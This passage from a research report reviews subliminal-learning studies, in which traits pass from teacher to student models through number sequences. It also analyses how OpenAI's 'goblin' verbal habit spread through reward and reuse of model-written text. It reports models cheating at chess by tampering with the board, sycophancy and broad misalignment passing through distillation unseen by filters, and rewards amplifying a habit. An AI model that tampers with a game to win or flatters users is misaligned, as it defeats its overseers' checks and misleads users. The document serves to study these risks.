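With the Qwen prompt in both training and testing, the preference rises and then falls as LoRA rank increases. It is strongest at rank 32, falls to 10.3% at rank 512, and disappears under full fine-tuning. The best rank depends on the animal. The preference for cats peaks at 39.0% at rank 8 and falls to 1.2% at rank 256. Nief and colleagues suggest that a LoRA of very low rank can't learn the signal, while a model with more capacity can learn the teacher's digit frequencies directly, without the preference. Drake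 and Eberstadt gave a similar explanation for why insecure code moved Qwen toward a misaligned persona under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning.

The rate of about 13% with an empty prompt is probably just how often Qwen names wolves without a system prompt. It hardly changes with the rank, and students trained with the ChatGPT prompt also named wolves 11% to 13% of the time when the test prompt was empty. If that is the baseline, changing the prompt removes the learned preference completely.

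The preference seems to be attached to specific tokens. For cats and eagles, switching the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, and switching it on everywhere except there recovered very little. With "Claude" in place of "Qwen" in both prompts, the wolf preference rose to as much as 75.8%, but the cat preference never exceeded 2.6%. The token doesn't have to be a name, since the eagle preference reached 46.2% with a nonsense prompt about ceiling fans and carburettors. When the prompt was empty, the signal moved to the markers that begin and end each turn. A change in general character shouldn't depend on such details, so these students seem to have learned to react to a familiar context.

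Blank and colleagues' results partly fit this account. They also found no transfer of animal preferences under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. Nief and colleagues found that at LoRA ranks below 64, a single direction in the weight change was enough for most of the effect, as one would expect if the student learns mainly one vector.

The phrase "LoRA artifact" is too strong, though. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with vectors for manners such as talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare, and generated 100,000 number sequences from each teacher. Students trained on these sequences with full fine-tuning picked up the manner, though less often than with LoRA. The cosine similarity between the teacher's vector and the change in the student was above 0.3 for every trait. Transfer also works in the digit-recognition network when training can change all the weights. Low rank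 seems to concentrate the effect enough for a weak preference to show in a language model's answers, but transfer doesn't require it.

The two groups disagree about whether the trait transfers under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's change separately. Blank and colleagues found that SGD transferred no preference for cats, even when it reduced the training loss as much as Adam did. They traced this to a small fraction of LoRA weights whose very large gradients drowned out the signal. Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. The one-step calculation doesn't settle this, because it gives the sign of the change but not whether the change is large enough to notice. Other settings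 also differed between the studies. At rank 8, for example, Blank and colleagues multiplied the LoRA's contribution by four and Nief and colleagues by one, which may help explain why cat students reached 67.7% in the first study and 39.0% in the second.

Cloud and colleagues found strong transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so the LoRA explanation can't be checked there.

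### Whether the numbers mean anything

In one sense, the number sequences are evidence about the teacher. The cat prompt lowered Qwen's loss on the cat-loving teacher's sequences by 0.141 per token. A sequence of 40 tokens is therefore about

$$e^{40 \times 0.141} \approx 280$$

times as probable with the prompt as without it. If the default assistant and a cat-lover are two characters that Qwen can play, Bayes' rule would strongly favour the cat-lover after a single sequence. Part of this ratio may come from having any prompt of this kind, since Blank and colleagues expected, and corrected for, a large component shared by the vectors for different traits. Still, the calculation has the same form as the intermediate view's inference from a speaker's manner to a speaker's values.

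But this evidence exists only for one set of weights. Under the intermediate view, the associations come from human writing, so different models trained on similar text should associate similar traits with a sarcastic speaker. Sarcasm features did become stronger in all four open models that Vetter and colleagues trained on harmful advice. Nothing comparable happens with numbers. In the reverse experiment, OLMo learned no preference for cats from the number sequences of a Qwen model that preferred them, and steering a model with OLMo's own vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

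*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides more evidence that the link is in the weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the teacher's and student's weights, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise has no meaning, so this result would be hard to explain if the digits carried a message about animals.

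Subliminal learning therefore shows sharing in the sense that the same weights affect a model's choice of digits and its answers about animals, so training on one can change the other. This doesn't mean that a digit pattern expresses a preference, or that a goblin metaphor expresses a value. A verbal habit and a value could be connected in this way in one model but not in another, and knowing what the habit suggests about human speakers wouldn't help a developer predict which models connect them.

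### Preferences, manners and harmful dispositions

Most of the evidence concerns animal preferences, which are harmless and easy to count. These preferences can also show up outside text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used student models to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the student's favourite animal more often than it did with the original model, but preferences for colours and artistic styles had no such effect. However, a method that examines only a student's weights identified the trait in nearly every case, including traits that never appeared in the images, so a trait can be present in a model's weights without being visible in a particular kind of output.

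A manner of speaking can also pass through numbers. Blank and colleagues prompted one teacher to love haiku and another to be a pirate. A student trained on the first teacher's numbers answered a question about a river with a short poem about whispering currents. The pirate student described its typical day as "plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing". The pirate prompt called for a whole character, so it's unsurprising that the student picked up the conduct along with the vocabulary. The haiku student is a better test for this report's question, but the judge scored only whether its answers had become more haiku-like, not whether its advice had changed.

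Dubiński and colleagues tested cheating as well as preferences and manners. They steered a Qwen model to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. This teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game. It then wrote 100,000 number sequences, and three students trained on them. The table compares this experiment with the one on letter counting and a third, in which the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The last column shows the student's increase divided by the teacher's.

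| Trait | Training data | Comparison rate | Student | Teacher | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Unrelated answers | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 48% |
| French after a female name | Numbers and probabilities | 0.0% | 23.5% | 95.5% | 25% |
| Cheating at chess | Numbers and probabilities | 10.9% | 58.3% | about 100% | 53% |

The chess result has good controls. Students of an unsteered teacher and of teachers steered with random vectors cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make Qwen cheat. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students outside the control groups cheated in at least half of theirs. The experiment covers only tampering with a chess board, so these students may still be honest about other subjects, such as medicine.

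In the French and chess experiments, the students also learned the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position, not just the token it chose. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the French experiment with only the written numbers, they needed 50 times as much data, and the student answered in French at most 17.0% of the time. A company that trains one model to imitate another may have these probabilities, but someone who copies text from the web does not.

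Sycophancy is closer to the habits that users complain about. Madl trained student models to imitate sycophantic teachers but excluded words of agreement and correction from what the students imitated. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. But they were trained on the kind of prompts that bring out sycophancy, so the data was incomplete rather than unrelated to the trait.

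The most detailed study of how broad misalignment transfers is *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made teacher models harmful by training them on one kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice or bad summaries of financial texts. Student models then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts in one of three ways: copying the teacher's answers, matching the teacher's probabilities for those answers, or writing their own answers, with the teacher supplying only the probability of each token the student had chosen. The students became misaligned under all three methods, and more so under the two that used probabilities than under copying.

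The third method is the most revealing because the student never sees any text the teacher wrote. Misalignment still transfers, even though a filter would have no teacher text to search for harmful content. When Askin and colleagues kept the same teacher and changed only the data, for example to maths problems, the amount of misalignment in the student changed. The teacher determined where the misalignment was strongest, so students of a teacher that had learned to give bad advice were most misaligned when giving advice, even on other subjects.

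Good behaviour transferred in the same way, since training misaligned students with an aligned teacher restored their alignment. A developer who trains a new model on an earlier model's text, as OpenAI has done, would therefore have to test the earlier model's values, particularly if both models start from the same weights. Even with every mention of goblins removed, the text could still carry other traits.

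## Whether a spreading verbal habit signals a hardening character

The goblin habit grew over several versions of ChatGPT, and training on text from earlier models also seems to have helped it spread. OpenAI investigated the habit and published its findings in April 2026. Almost all of the findings are word counts, which may be weak evidence about character, though a developer who sees a habit spread like this might worry that a particular character is becoming fixed in the model.

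### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include both. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

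GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions a few months later. They were especially common in answers to users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt described a playful mentor who is passionate about truth and critical thinking and who undercuts pretension through "playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Compared with the overall average, the rate was $66.7/2.5 \approx 26.7$ times as high in Nerdy answers and $33.3/97.5 \approx 0.34$ times as high in the rest, so Nerdy answers contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other answers.

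The prompt alone could explain some of this difference, but not why the habit grew from version to version. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. That percentage measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was. Consistency matters more here because chance associations between a word and a high reward mostly cancel out.

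The reward may have amplified an existing habit. The blog Ace Linguist (2026) dates the first frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in its author's chats to late March 2025, about a month after GPT-4.5 came out. One person's chats are weak evidence, but OpenAI also says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

### The same rise without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as goblin mentions increased with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. This means the model had not simply learned to mention goblins under that prompt.

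The same proportional rise can produce very different numbers of goblin mentions. If 2% of Nerdy answers mention goblins, other answers do so 78 times less often, and training triples the odds of a mention in both, the share of answers that mention goblins rises by far more percentage points among Nerdy answers.

| Context | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 2.0% | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
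| Without it | 0.026% | 0.077% | 0.05 points |

A user who never chose Nerdy would see a goblin in one answer out of 1,300 instead of one out of 3,900. Both rates roughly triple because the log-odds rise by the same amount, $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, in both contexts. OpenAI's curves therefore suggest that training changed something the model uses both with and without the Nerdy prompt.

That could be a stronger tendency to write "goblin", or a more playful persona that makes many kinds of joke more likely. OpenAI's curves track only mentions of the creatures, so they fit either explanation. OpenAI could tell the two explanations apart by counting puns, pet names and other playful touches in the same samples. If the persona had changed, these should have become more common without the Nerdy prompt too.

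### The loop through model-written text

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word. The word then becomes more common in rollouts, the answers that a model writes during this training. Developers reuse some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to use the word. The next rollouts can then contain even more of it.

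Copying alone does not make a habit grow, because a model trained on a fair sample of its own answers should use a word about as often as before. The sample has to favour the word somehow. In the example above, suppose that 10% of the reused answers come from Nerdy training and the rest from other contexts. The share with goblins is then

$$0.1 \times 5.8\% + 0.9 \times 0.077\% \approx 0.65\%$$

If developers remove the Nerdy prompt from the training examples, the model learns to mention goblins in 0.65% of ordinary answers, about eight times the previous rate. If they keep the prompt, the model may learn to associate the word with it. OpenAI doesn't say which it did. A selection process that slightly favored goblin answers would have a similar effect. If each round multiplied their odds by 1.5, five rounds would multiply them by 7.6.

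OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which supports the loop explanation. But it has not reported training the same model without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from the loop and how much came directly from the reward.

### What the remedies changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex for that model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

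Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this doesn't show that the model had changed. If every Nerdy user had switched to another mode and seen goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions in ChatGPT would have fallen by about 66% with no change to the weights.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used words like "goblin" more than GPT-5.4 did. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a site where users compare anonymous models, also saw more goblins, gremlins and trolls from GPT-5.5. LMArena used no instruction to suppress them. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI knew what to remove, so the increase doesn't show that the habit resisted removal.

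### Three meanings of entrenchment

A trait becomes entrenched when it grows stronger, more general or harder to remove over successive rounds of training. Someone who calls the goblins entrenched could mean any of these three things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The word became more frequent | A rising rate across versions | A 175% rise after GPT-5.1, and further increases with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |
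| The habit spread to new contexts | A rising rate where the reward did not apply | A similar proportional rise without the Nerdy prompt, and goblins in GPT-5.5 |
| The character behind the word changed | Different advice, choices or treatment of users across many subjects | None |

OpenAI documents well that the verbal habit became more frequent and spread more widely. It reports no test of whether the models prone to mentioning goblins became less honest, more flattering or more careless with medical questions. Without such a test, the rising use of the word doesn't show whether the models' values changed or stayed the same.

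### The same goblins can spread or stay put

Even if a verbal habit spreads widely, that is poor evidence that the model's character has changed if the spread depends on incidental details of training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had Qwen answer ordinary requests using the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include the word "goblin". They then trained separate copies of the models on these answers, each with a different system prompt, and counted mentions of goblins in new answers given under that prompt and others.

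| Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| "You are a helpful assistant", Llama | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Average of three other prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| The same three, after earlier goblin training with no system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The word became common under the training prompt every time, but whether it spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt and on earlier training. When the training prompt was the Nerdy sentence, the word's rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit hardly spread.

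A small leak can matter in a product with many users, which may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's finding. For the three prompts in the table, goblins were about 160 times as common under the training prompt as elsewhere. The comparable ratio in ChatGPT was 78, and users still noticed. They would soon notice a word that appeared in 0.4% of ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues propose a hierarchy of personas in which the default assistant influences the model's behaviour in every context and a prompt such as "be an angel" adds a local persona. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared persona, so the new habit spreads. To test this, they averaged the model's activations under each prompt over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance from the average with no system prompt. Habits learned under more distant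 prompts spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama across the goblin habit and three other behaviours. But one of the prompts is a string of random tokens, which describes no character. The distance may therefore reflect how differently the model processes two prompts, whether or not a persona is involved.

The effect of earlier training is smaller than it looks in the table, because the first round alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. The second round added about 22 percentage points after the first, but almost nothing on its own. So if a developer builds one version of a model on another, an old habit could make the effects of later personality training spread more to other prompts. The habit would then be entrenched in a fairly strong sense, without the model needing to have acquired new values.

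One result from Zhao and colleagues does connect the goblins to something closer to a value. They trained models to praise users who had solved a maths problem correctly, then counted how often the models also endorsed wrong solutions. Without earlier training, the rate was 20.7 points higher under the training prompt than under others. When the models were first trained on goblins with no system prompt, the gap was 7.4 points, so the sycophancy had become less specific to its context. But earlier training on the other behaviours also narrowed such gaps, so the effect isn't special to goblins. The result also concerns how far sycophancy spreads once a developer has trained it, not whether goblins make a model sycophantic.

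### A favourite word or a playful character?

The main reason to think the habit is superficial is its cause. OpenAI found a specific reward that favoured creature words, and neither the reward nor the explanation for its effect involves a change in how the model treats people. OpenAI's remedies, a data filter and a list of banned creatures, also targeted words. Zhao and colleagues found that a goblin habit can be confined to one prompt without being removed. When they penalised Qwen for changing its answers under the default prompt, goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. A habit that developers can so easily restrict to one context does not seem essential to the assistant's character.

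Other details suggest that the habit was larger than one word. OpenAI found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Pigeons and ogres have little in common except that both suit a slightly scruffy joke. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "tragic little digital swamp creature". The second phrase makes the same joke without naming any of the six creatures in OpenAI's ban. Users probably picked the funniest examples, but these look like a manner of speaking that can use many different nouns.

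OpenAI says the reward favoured metaphors with creatures in general, so it could still have produced the whole family of creature words without changing a persona. The model may have learned "pigeon" and "goblin" separately, or learned a type of metaphor that doesn't otherwise affect its behaviour.

The complaint about overfamiliarity is harder to dismiss, since familiarity is partly a way of treating someone. If the Nerdy reward caused both the goblin mentions and the overfamiliar tone, the goblin mentions were one sign of a broader change. But GPT-5.1 could have become overfamiliar for another reason, and OpenAI gives no figures for familiarity over time to compare with the word counts.

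OpenAI also kept asking for much of the playful manner after it banned words such as "goblin". According to CDR.cz's *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů. Interní pravidla OpenAI zní jako pořádná satira* and a Czech report on the Codex instructions, the prompt for GPT-5.5 calls for a warm, playful and curious personality. Codex is therefore meant to be just as playful without mentioning goblins, so the ban can't show whether the word and the manner depend on the same thing.

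If the playful persona did become stronger, then on the intermediate view it would have the values that the training text associates with such a speaker. Nerdy jokes about creatures don't suggest malice, and programmers have made them for decades. A commenter on *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a forum post about the habit, quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome gathers the characters that a user types. The Nerdy prompt even included an instruction to be enthusiastic about truth. More likely side effects would be too much familiarity, or a joke in reply to someone who is frightened, and an evaluation that tests only for malicious advice could miss both.

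### Tests since the goblins, and cases elsewhere

No published work seems to measure whether removing the words also removed the manner. The same forum post describes a quick test of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten answers to each prompt. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. The post treats the results as evidence against an effect of training on human preferences, and slightly favors the explanation that coding personas sometimes bring out a weak state.

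Ten answers are too few to rule out a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing none in ten is $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$. OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with both ideas, since a reward strengthened the habit and a persona prompt made it far more common. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times with no system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt, which forbids irrelevant talk of goblins. The prompt changed the model's stated opinion of goblins, which is hardly a value disposition.

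OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the ban. Anyone could use it to compare how familiar and playful GPT-5.5 is with and without the instruction, but this would only test the effect of a prompt. To learn whether goblin training changes character, a researcher could ask the models that Zhao and colleagues trained for advice on money, medicine and marriage. The control models would need to be trained on the same nerdy answers without the creatures, because the training data contains more than the word "goblin" and includes, for example, an answer about the ancient wisdom of the goblins to a user who asks for the time in Perth.

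Comparable cases at other developers are scarce. Futurism's *OpenAI Strangely Concerned About Goblins* describes one from Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos. Mythos brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy, and when users asked about him, it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." This is a recurring subject more than a verbal tic. It could reflect a preference for Fisher's ideas, or only a strong association between philosophy and his name. Asking Mythos to judge Fisher's arguments with his name removed would help distinguish between these explanations.

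ChatGPT may also have started swearing more. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reports that its writer and other users had noticed the change. If someone confirmed the increase, it would be a better test of character than the goblins, because Hunter's experiment with Llama gives a specific prediction that swearing nobody asked for should come with cruder and more opinionated answers, and perhaps a few selfish ones.

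Habits that involve a distinctive word are also the most likely to become public. *Where the goblins came from* prompted another forum post, *the goblins are the paperclips*, which argues that people noticed this leak only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. The post predicts that most leaks will be less visible, such as a change in how confident a model sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question. Its claim that such leaks are much more common than the visible ones is a guess. But if a model became slightly more willing to endorse a bad investment, a developer could not detect the change by counting a word and would have to ask the model about investments.
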